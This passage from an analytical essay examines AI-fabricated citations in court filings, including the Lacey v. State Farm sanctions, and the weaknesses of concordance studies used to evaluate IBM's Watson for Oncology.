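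An error enters the database only if somebody looks up the citation, the judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Courts don't have much time to look up citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, who wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding erroneous AI citations. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge gave a warning without determining whether the brief contained any hallucinations, and Charlotin's citation checker then found at least two. As more judges and lawyers use such checkers, the number of recorded errors could rise even if briefs got no worse.

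The count has fallen recently, however. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited his database and wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating".

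Part of the fall may come from delays in finding decisions. At least 50 of the 912 cases in the January copy dated from that month, so at most 862 were from earlier years. The latest figures imply about 940 from those years, so Charlotin has since added dozens of older cases, and he will probably add more from the latest quarters too. But he has also been adding cases of all dates more slowly, at between three and four a day since early October, down from about five. The decline is probably real, but smaller than the quarterly figures suggest.

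AI use has risen in the meantime. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involve AI and fewer lead to orders like these, the risk per filing has probably gone down. This could be because tools are better, lawyers are more careful, or errors have shifted from invented cases to misdescribed real ones, which are harder for a court to notice. But Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's free default model invented more citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024, so not every tool has improved.

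A random sample of filings would give a much better estimate. If researchers sampled 1,000 briefs and found fabricated citations in ten, the rate among all briefs would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. They might have to check 20,000 citations, although software could do a first pass. Finding the rate for AI-assisted briefs alone would be harder, because researchers can't always tell which briefs those are.

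### Why a retired judge found invented cases persuasive

The best record of how such errors get past experienced readers comes from *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 dispute between a homeowner and her insurer. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to manage the exchange of evidence. He asked for briefs on which documents the insurer could keep confidential. Lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, submitted a ten-page brief for the plaintiff.

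According to Wilner's 2025 sanctions order in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Wilner wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities. He came close to including them in a judicial order, and discovered that some didn't exist only when he looked them up to learn more.

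Expertise did little to help lawyers catch the invented authorities, because they mostly supported sound propositions. Wilner noted that they weren't too far off the actual law. One of the non-existent cases, *Booth v. Allstate*, was cited for a rule that the plaintiff's lawyers later found in decisions from other states. An expert who tests a citation by asking whether it sounds right will accept one like that, and may be more comfortable with it the better she knows the law. Someone judging a blind comparison without opening the sources can make the same mistake.

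The lawyers' sworn statements show how the brief got that far. A senior lawyer at Ellis George was preparing for another trial, so he sent his colleagues an outline that he had researched with CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool. He didn't tell them he had used AI. The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief verified the cases that he himself had found on Westlaw, but he assumed that Ellis George had already checked the ones in the outline. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft and assumed that someone would check the citations before filing.

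K&L Gates had blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel until they completed the firm's training on it, but that policy could not help when another firm emailed them the AI research.

Someone who checked three of the 27 citations at random would have had a 72% chance of finding one or more of the nine errors, but only a 21% chance of finding at least one of the two invented cases. Some of the other errors were as minor as a wrong page number, and a checker who found one of those might have corrected it without checking the rest.

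Although the brief had the law roughly right, Wilner refused to consider it, denied the plaintiff the evidence she had asked for and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

### Corrections that left errors in place

Before he knew about the AI, Wilner had emailed the lawyers in *Lacey* to say that he couldn't confirm two of their authorities. They removed those two and sent a new version the same day, with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. Lawyers in several other cases have done something similar:

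- In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, a lawyer admitted to revising a brief with AI and filed a correction. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that it removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.
- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases and left in the statements of law that had depended on them. Vaquill reports that the judge called this a cover-up, and that the financial penalties came to about $110,000.
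- Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more of them, as Masnick reported in June 2026.
- A court order from May 2026 concerns a lawyer who asked Claude to fix errors that had already been flagged, then filed the result without reviewing it.

These are the worst examples of corrections, since a judge has less to write about when a lawyer fixes everything the first time. Even so, these lawyers had received a specific warning and had every reason to check the whole brief. Most seem to have treated the flagged errors as the only ones. Fabrications tend to cluster, so one invented case is a good reason to distrust everything else from the same source.

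A practitioner testing a tool herself can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If she finds one bad citation in the tool's memo, corrects it and then judges the memo on its other merits, she ignores the most useful result of the trial.

### Errors in judges' own orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion with false quotations in a securities case. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had blocked parts of a state law in an order that named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, both judges traced the errors to their staff. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft.

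Both judges explained that the orders had gone out before the usual review in chambers. That review may well be good at catching errors, but how much it protects also depends on how often people skip it. The parties' lawyers noticed the problems because they knew the cases and had a strong interest in the outcome. An error in an order that neither side wanted to challenge could have lasted much longer.

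### Which tools and which firms

Legal AI tools can fabricate citations, as general chatbots do. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by a federal appeals court in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, according to Vaquill. The court warned that buying a tool from a reputable legal technology company does not remove the risk. Magesh and colleagues had already found hallucinations in tools of this type, and *Farris* shows that such errors can get past a lawyer and into an appeal.

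The records are a poor basis for comparing products. Of the 587 entries for American lawyers that Vaquill counted, only 117 name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. We can't tell which product is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each one for research. A named tool also may not have caused the errors. The senior lawyer in *Lacey* wasn't sure whether one of his three AI tools had produced the errors or he had introduced some himself when copying out his notes.

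In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found that 90% of the firms responsible were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Such firms make up much of the profession, which explains part of this share. Large firms also have more people to check citations, so they may catch more bad drafts before filing.

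Large firms have also filed fabricated citations, including K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, had to apologise to a court for doing so in April 2026.

### Failures of diligence, or of tools?

Many judges and lawyers read these cases as failures of diligence. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Anyone can check whether a case exists by searching for it. Pfefferkorn points out that lawyers, including very good ones, made mistakes long before AI.

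The penalties courts impose fit this reading. They depend heavily on how the lawyer behaved, so their size is a bad guide to how serious the AI's error was. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a case that didn't exist, an error that came from Bloomberg Law, an established research service. Charlotin records that the judge found the mistake inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

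This reading is right about who is responsible, because a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, whatever software helped to write it. It also explains the invented cases well, since a quick search would have exposed nearly all of them. It is a weaker explanation for real cases cited for points they don't support, since even a careful lawyer may misread a decision.

This reading can't be the whole explanation. If Charlotin is right that better models have reduced the number of cases, the quality of the tools matters too.

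A self-test can still mislead even if the problem is that lawyers don't verify citations under pressure. A lawyer choosing a tool would then need to know how she and her colleagues will behave the night before a deadline, and she can't learn that by comparing two memos on a quiet afternoon. She may well check every citation during the test, because checking is its purpose, and then stop once the tool is part of her routine.

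Some of the old habits were also more sensible than the diligence argument implies. Before AI, a colleague who put a case in an outline had usually seen it somewhere. The citation might have been inaccurate, but the case was very unlikely to be made up. Overworked lawyers could reasonably accept the modest risk of relying on a trusted colleague's research. That risk became much greater when the colleague started using AI, especially if he didn't mention it.

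### Whether early success led lawyers to check less

Lawyers who adopt a tool after a few good results might gradually stop verifying its work. If that happens often, a successful self-test could both lead users to overestimate the tool's reliability and make them worse at catching its errors. The lawyers' own explanations offer little direct support for this.

According to Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, the most common excuse since 2023 is that the lawyer didn't know AI had been used. Some blamed a junior colleague, and a few blamed a client. One California lawyer claimed to have mistaken Google's AI summaries for ordinary search results. If these accounts are true, good experience with AI can't have made the lawyers complacent, because they didn't think they were relying on it. But the accounts are self-serving, and judges disbelieved several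 of them.

Others pleaded ignorance of the risk. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. That was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now. AFP quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and wrote that ignorance "is no longer an excuse". Lawyers also cite heavy caseloads, illness and family responsibilities. The senior lawyer in *Lacey* had read the California bar's guidance and knew he had to check his sources, so he couldn't plead ignorance. He blamed haste and a failure to tell his colleagues what he had done.

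The two best-documented cases don't fit the complacency explanation either. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before *Mata*, so he had no earlier success with it. The lawyer in *Lacey* had recently come across CoCounsel in a training session, and he doesn't mention any run of good results with it in his statement.

In both cases, a lawyer relied on a colleague's past success. LoDuca trusted Schwartz after working with him for 25 years, and the K&L Gates partner said his long experience with the senior lawyer and that lawyer's firm had left him with no doubts about the citations. But those colleagues had earned their good records using other methods, so the records were not evidence that their chatbot research would be reliable.

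Still, court orders are a weak test of the complacency theory. Judges ask whether the lawyer verified the citations, and have little reason to ask how often the tool had been right before. A lawyer who had relied on AI successfully for a year might not mention it, in case the court checked her earlier briefs. The orders also leave out lawyers who grew just as careless but were lucky, and those who used AI for years and kept checking.

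Repeat cases don't settle whether getting caught makes lawyers check their citations. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. Those four orders came so close together that he could have filed all the briefs before a judge questioned the first.

A firm could test the theory on its own lawyers by planting a few errors in AI drafts during their first weeks with a tool and again six months later, then comparing the share they caught each time. It would correct any errors they missed before the work left the firm.

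## Watson for Oncology from agreement studies to hospital use

An oncologist can't check a treatment recommendation as easily as a judge can look up a citation, because good treatment often fails and some patients recover despite poor treatment. IBM and the hospitals that tried its Watson for Oncology system, which recommended cancer treatments, mostly measured concordance instead, or how often the system agreed with a panel of doctors. Many of the published rates were high, but hospitals' experience with the system was much more mixed.

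### Three projects that shared a name

The original Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then used the name for several medical projects, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others.

| Project | Hospital | Purpose | Clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Memorial Sloan Kettering, New York, trained it | Recommend treatments for a patient | Hospitals on five continents |
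| Oncology Expert Advisor | MD Anderson, Houston, developed it with IBM | Help other oncologists match MD Anderson's care | None |
| Watson for Genomics | University of North Carolina (UNC) tested it | Match a tumour's mutations with drugs and clinical trials | UNC and the US Department of Veterans Affairs, among others |

IBM's figures sometimes combined its products. In August 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, wrote that 230 hospitals and health organisations were using IBM's cancer tools, which had reached 84,000 patients. His statement, reprinted in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, covered Watson for Oncology, the genomics product and a tool that matched patients with clinical trials. Some news reports gave the 230 hospitals as the total for Watson for Oncology alone.

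### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

The fullest account of how the system worked is a September 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, republished by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse typed in each patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The system then sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It also showed studies and other background reading.

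About two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what Watson should recommend, and the literature search only added supporting material. Some users thought the recommendations came from the medical literature, or from the treatment of patients everywhere. A doctor at Jupiter described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers train the system on bladder cancer. One question was what to recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist pointed out that they had no good evidence for marking any option green. They had to choose colours anyway. Later sessions would add the hospital's real cases, but Watson was trained on the doctors' treatment preferences rather than on how long patients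 lived.

Many of Watson for Oncology's training cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors had made up the patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes an IBM presentation from July 2017 that listed the number of these cases for eight cancers, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer. The presentation included the criticism that nobody had used statistics to decide how many cases were enough.

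Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had started with real patients' records, but that IBM had found synthetic cases more suitable. There are sensible reasons to use synthetic cases, since old records reflect older treatments and invented cases can cover options that the hospital's own patients rarely received. But these reasons don't show that the invented patients resembled real ones, which Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT he would want to check. Meanwhile, IBM told customers on its website that Watson analysed patients' data against "thousands of historical cases".

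Because Watson's recommendations were separate from the studies it displayed, the two could also fail to match. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only for patients whose cancer had spread there, and the study Watson displayed in support was about those patients. This resembles the misgrounded answers that Magesh and colleagues found in legal tools, in which the source is real but doesn't support the claim.

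### The 638 breast cancers at Manipal

The best-known concordance study came from the Manipal cancer centre in Bengaluru, India. Its tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together, made recommendations for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared these with Watson's 2016 recommendations for the same cases and reported 93% agreement. Several of the paper's authors worked for IBM.

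Two decisions about the method raised that figure. The first was to count a case as agreement if the board's treatment was anywhere in Watson's green or orange groups. If Watson marked one treatment green and three orange, the board could choose any of the four and the case would count as agreement. This is a reasonable way to test whether Watson listed the board's treatment as acceptable, but it is only weak evidence that Watson would have selected the same one.

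The second was to have the board re-review only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson. Updating the board's decisions was reasonable, because some dated from 2014 and Watson was using knowledge from 2016. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, which announced an earlier version of the results, reported 73% agreement with the original decisions and 90% after the re-review. IBM took the increase as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science.

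The study's design could also have produced the increase. Agreement could only go up because the board reviewed only the disagreements again, although it might have changed its mind on some of the other cases too. Suppose medicine had not changed, and the board had a 73% chance of choosing a treatment on Watson's list each time it considered any case. Reviewing the 27% of cases with disagreements again would turn 73% of them into agreements and raise the total to 93%.

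Real boards are more consistent than that, and treatments did change over those years, so some of the increase was probably genuine. The second review was also blinded, which guards against deliberate deference to Watson. But the study can't show how much of the increase came from advances in treatment. Measuring that would have required re-reviewing all 638 cases, or at least a random sample of those where the board had first agreed with Watson.

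Agreement was much lower for metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. The Hospitalist reports 79% agreement with the board's original decisions in the 514 cases where the cancer had not spread, and IBM reported 45% for metastatic cases. Combined, these rates give about 72% agreement overall, so the 45% must describe the comparison before the re-review. The review article *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports the 45% alongside the 90%, as though both came from the same comparison.

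IBM said of the metastatic cases that "Watson wasn't wrong" and had often found good treatments that doctors overrode because of a patient's circumstances. That may well be true of many cases, since a patient can reasonably refuse a treatment that would make her too ill to attend her daughter's wedding. But if agreement is evidence that the system is right, and any disagreement is put down to doctors considering something else, no result can count against the system.

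### Lower rates in other places

IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* lists concordance rates from several hospitals. At Manipal, the rate was 96% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer. A Thai hospital's overall rate was 83%. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, it was 73% for high-risk colon cancer and 49% for certain gastric cancers. In an unpublished Danish study, local doctors agreed with Watson about 33% of the time.

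Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies of 2,463 patients in India, China and South Korea. They reported 81.5% agreement when orange options counted, though their figures by stage of cancer add up to 84%. When only green options counted, agreement fell to 52.7%. The two rates come from slightly different sets of studies, but seven studies reported every category separately, which allows a direct comparison:

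| Where the doctors' treatment appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended (green) | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration (orange) | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended (red) | 166 | 10% |
| Not covered by Watson | 110 | 6% |

Gastric cancer had the lowest agreement, at 58% with orange options and 30% without them. Leaving out cases that the system can't handle can also raise a study's agreement rate. One Chinese lung cancer study started with 182 patients, excluded 33 whose cases Watson didn't support, and reported 65.8% agreement for the other 149. Counting the excluded cases as disagreements would have lowered the rate to 54%.

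Watson marked a treatment red if there was a specific reason not to give it to that patient or clear evidence against it. In about one case in ten, a hospital's specialists had chosen a treatment that Watson warned against. Either Watson or the specialists may have been badly wrong, but there were also more innocent explanations. In the Chinese lung cancer study, agreement would have risen from 65.8% to 93.2% if Watson had included two drugs that Chinese doctors commonly used. Elsewhere, patients couldn't afford a drug or their insurance didn't cover it.

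One disagreement in the lung cancer study was more serious. The patient also had active tuberculosis, which the doctors treated first because the chemotherapy and radiotherapy that Watson recommended could have made it spread fast enough to be fatal. A concordance rate gives this case the same weight as a disagreement over two equally good drugs.

Some of the variation reflected how closely local doctors resembled Watson's trainers. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* compared Watson with three American breast cancer experts, who chose one of its red options in 12% of 223 reviews. The expert who had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering differed from Watson the least. She chose a green option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues, though that gap could be due to chance. Seven of the 88 patients accounted for 59% of the disagreements,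 so their cases would have been a good place to start looking for mistakes by Watson or the experts.

Arriaga, Hekmat and colleagues, in *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology*, found that Watson's recommendations matched those of tumour boards more often than those of individual clinicians. They suggest that boards follow evidence and guidelines more closely. If so, Watson's recommendation was the better one in some of its disagreements with individuals, but a concordance rate can't confirm that.

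A high agreement rate also needs a baseline, just as Claude's agreement with the Supreme Court had to be compared with always predicting reversal. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of tools for tumour boards, lists 93.2% agreement for MATE, a system designed to help breast cancer boards follow guidelines. The patients and counting rules differed, so this doesn't show that MATE was as good as Watson, but it suggests that 93% agreement was not remarkable for breast cancer.

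### What 90% agreement can mean

Suppose each of 100 patients has one right treatment, and a panel recommends the right treatment for 90 of them and a wrong one for the other 10. Three systems each agree with the panel on 90 patients.

| System | Agrees, both right | Agrees, both wrong | Disagrees, system right | Disagrees, system wrong | System right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
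| B | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 |

All three systems have a concordance of 90%, but System A is always right and System C is wrong about one patient in five. Concordance also rewards imitation, so a system that copied all the panel's mistakes would score 100%, higher than System A. The lawyer's self-test had the same fault, because she used her own memo as the answer key.

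High agreement also limits how much a system can improve the panel's decisions. With 90% concordance, it can correct the panel on at most ten patients in 100, and it reaches ten only if it is right every time they disagree. STAT's reporters saw an example at Jupiter, where Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. One oncologist said the background material made him more confident in the choice, but he had learned nothing new from Watson.

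Customising Watson for a hospital could make this problem worse. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, the program's manager, Nan Chen, said doctors saw little point in teaching Watson their own treatments and then having it repeat them. MRDM, a company working with IBM to introduce the system in the Netherlands, told STAT that it was interested in whether Watson would challenge doctors' thinking, not in how often it agreed with them.

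A system that reproduces a good panel's advice can still be valuable where there is no panel. Somashekhar, who led the Manipal study, said that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for. If Watson could match the board in seconds, those patients might get something close to the board's advice. This is the best argument for concordance studies, and it holds as long as the other patients resemble those in the study and the panel's advice was good.

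Concordance doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is, so researchers have to measure severity separately. Suppose System B disagrees with the panel about ten of 100 patients. For nine of them, either treatment would work about equally well, but for the tenth, System B's recommendation could be fatal. (The earlier example assumed a single right treatment for simplicity.) System B's concordance would still be 90%. To find the tenth patient, researchers would have to show both recommendations to independent oncologists, without saying which was the system's, and ask whether either would be dangerous. The oncologists would also need to review some of the agreements, because a system and a panel can make the same dangerous mistake.

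### What the genomics study measured

The UNC study of Watson for Genomics had a better design, because it also measured what the tool added. *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*, by Patel, Michelini and colleagues, covered 1,018 cancer patients whose tumour DNA the hospital had sequenced. A molecular tumour board, which specialises in interpreting such results, had already looked for "actionable" mutations, meaning ones that might affect treatment or qualify the patient for a clinical trial. Watson then analysed the same cases in about three minutes each. IBM employees were among the authors here too.

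Watson identified all the actionable mutations that the board had found. It also suggested adding eight genes to the actionable list, and a UNC committee accepted seven. As a result, 323 patients, or 32%, had an actionable mutation that the board had not reported. This is much stronger evidence than an agreement rate because people with the right expertise checked the tool's additions.

The finding might change treatment for only 47 of the 323 patients, just under 5% of the original 1,018. Of the other 276, 145 had no sign of disease by then, 98 had died, 29 were lost to follow-up and 4 had left the study. As far as Patel and colleagues knew, none of the patients with a new option later enrolled in a trial.

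Part of this drop came from using old cases. In live use, Watson would have produced its findings while more of the patients still needed treatment. Hospitals could also have simply added the seven genes to their own lists, but Patel and colleagues reply that such lists always need updating. In nearly a quarter of the 323 cases, the mutation had become actionable because a trial had opened within the previous month. Software is well suited to keeping up with such changes.

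IBM's publicity focused on the larger number. Before the paper came out, the director of UNC's cancer centre wrote in IBM's *As Seen On 60 Minutes* that a third of patients potentially had more options with Watson's help. In 2018 Kelly cited the 32% in response to reports that Watson had not benefited patients. By then the paper, which reported figures of 47 patients and no known trial enrolments, had been available for months. Patel and colleagues had cautioned that finding a mutation to target doesn't necessarily help the patient.

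### What hospitals found

By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but only two were in the United States. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. STAT's investigation in Scientific American found no independent study of whether the system worked. All but one of the published studies either had IBM staff as authors or were run by a paying customer.

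Andrew Norden, who was deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division until August 2017, disagreed that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson for Oncology. He pointed out that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers, and thought the case for giving doctors the best information was equally obvious. But a parachute's effect is immediate and enormous, while Watson mostly recommended treatments that doctors were already considering, so any benefit to patients would have been too small to see without a careful study.

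Doctors' opinions of Watson differed widely. At Gil Medical Center, patients sat with five doctors and a screen showing Watson's advice, and the head of the program said Watson helped junior doctors challenge their seniors with evidence. A Taiwanese hospital valued the time saved on literature searches. Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen dropped the project after finding the 33% agreement rate, and said Watson gave too much weight to American studies.

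The Danish result is a good argument for local head-to-head trials. The hospital tested Watson on its own patients instead of relying on the 90% agreement rates from elsewhere, and the 33% rate it found was enough to show that the system didn't suit the hospital. The low rate doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the Danish doctors' preferences could have been outdated.

UB Songdo, a hospital in Mongolia's capital, probably had the most to gain from Watson because it had no cancer specialists. Its generalists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Chen, whose company was the hospital's majority owner, said patients were now getting top-level expertise. That may be right, because the alternative was a doctor with little or no cancer training. But a bad recommendation was also most likely to reach the patient there, since nobody had the expertise to recognise it.

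### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on two presentations that Norden had given to IBM's managers a year earlier. The presentations described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's specialists and customers had found. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors shouldn't give it to such patients.

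The presentations also criticised the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden had co-authored the Manipal paper, so this criticism came from inside the research program. He told managers that well-informed customers would want evidence that Watson improved the quality of care, cut costs or increased compliance with guidelines, and that Watson as designed was unlikely to do any of these. He also warned that, with the product already on sale, a rigorous study could embarrass IBM and seriously damage its business.

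Customers criticized Watson more harshly in private than in public. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson "for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision", and couldn't use it for most cases. In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, the general manager of Watson Health, Deborah DiSanzo, told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took the system away. The Jupiter doctor's comment also shows that a hospital may buy a tool for reasons unrelated to any trial.

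Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation had come up during IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. The hospital added that the case showed why testing matters and that Watson was meant to supplement doctors' judgment, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing* quotes DiSanzo making the same point about internal testing. IBM also told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the previous year, some adding national treatment guidelines.

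This reply is fair to anyone who thinks a doctor gave that patient bevacizumab on Watson's advice. Developers test systems to find errors like this one, and a failure rate can't be calculated from a single example. The reply is weaker against the wider criticism, because Norden presented the case as one of several and blamed the way the system had been trained. A study that counted only agreement would have recorded the recommendation as one more mismatch.

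None of these reports identifies a patient whom Watson harmed. STAT wrote only that the documents contained no mention of harm. Fortune (2018) went further, saying no patients were harmed, while Healthcare Dive cited STAT as saying that none had died because of the advice. The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, since doctors made the final decisions and would probably have rejected an obviously dangerous drug.

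The absence of reported harm doesn't support a low estimate of the failure rate. If someone had followed all 84,000 patients and been able to recognise every case of harm, finding none would rule out a rate above about 1 in 28,000. But that total covers three products, and when a cancer patient dies, it is very hard to tell whether a less effective treatment was the cause.

### The Texas audit and the sale of Watson Health

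MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor was a separate project that began in 2012 with one group of blood disorders, then expanded to other leukaemias and to lung cancer. Texas Medical Center (2014) described it as a "knowledge equalizer" that would give practising oncologists the latest medical information.

The University of Texas audited the project after it had cost about $62 million. The trade publication CIO reports that almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to PwC, a consulting firm. By September 2016 no doctor was using the system to treat patients, and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. The agreement with IBM prohibited using the system in treatment because it wasn't ready. The system also couldn't work with the hospital's new electronic records.

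The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the auditors, who examined purchasing, found that MD Anderson had sidestepped the university's procurement rules. The auditors explicitly gave no opinion on the science or on how well the software worked. Their audit is therefore good evidence that the project was badly managed, but it shows almost nothing about the quality of Watson's recommendations. IBM told the *Wall Street Journal* that the initial pilot had been a success. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read doctors' notes, with their abbreviations and errors, had been much harder than anyone expected.

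In August 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* found that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back oncology projects with Watson, and that no published research showed Watson improving patients' outcomes. Kelly replied that physicians around the world had told the newspaper about benefits to their patients.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which turned them into a company called Merative. The sale confirmed that IBM's ambitions in healthcare had failed commercially, but it adds little to the evidence on accuracy, because an accurate product can also lose money.

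### How far the comparison with current tools goes

Watson for Oncology was much weaker than today's models and worked differently. Doctors had to train it separately for each type of cancer, and the first seven took nearly six years. Mark Kris, its lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had once changed within a week and Watson couldn't keep up. A current language model can answer questions about cancers that nobody specifically trained it on, and it can read a new guideline when a doctor supplies it.

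Watson's faults also differed from those of current language models. Watson reproduced one hospital's preferences and attached real studies to them, whereas a language model can invent a study. Watson's record therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current model recommends a dangerous treatment, and its commercial failure is no reason to expect that current models will fail commercially. Trials of today's tools, such as the ones in Nairobi, are better evidence of how those tools perform in clinics.

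The methods IBM and its partners used to evaluate Watson are more relevant, because researchers still use them. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a 2026 study from a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India, that compared ChatGPT with the hospital's tumour board. The main measure was concordance, which was moderate to high. The study was blinded, and collecting cases prospectively avoided the mismatch of dates that had complicated the Manipal study.

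The study covered 106 patients with tumours at 21 sites, or about five patients per site. Even if ChatGPT had made no dangerous recommendations, the study could only have ruled out a rate of such recommendations above about 3%, and it could have shown almost nothing about any single type of cancer.

Concordance is also likely to become less useful as models improve. When a system is worse than the panel, most disagreements are the system's mistakes, so the agreement rate is a rough guide to its quality. Once the system is better than the panel, more of the disagreements are the panel's mistakes, but they still lower the system's agreement rate. Researchers had this problem when they first scored STARA, the statute-search system, against the federal attorneys' survey. A hospital that rejected a current model for agreeing with its board only 80% of the time might be turning down good advice.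 To know, it would have to find out who was right in the other 20% of cases.
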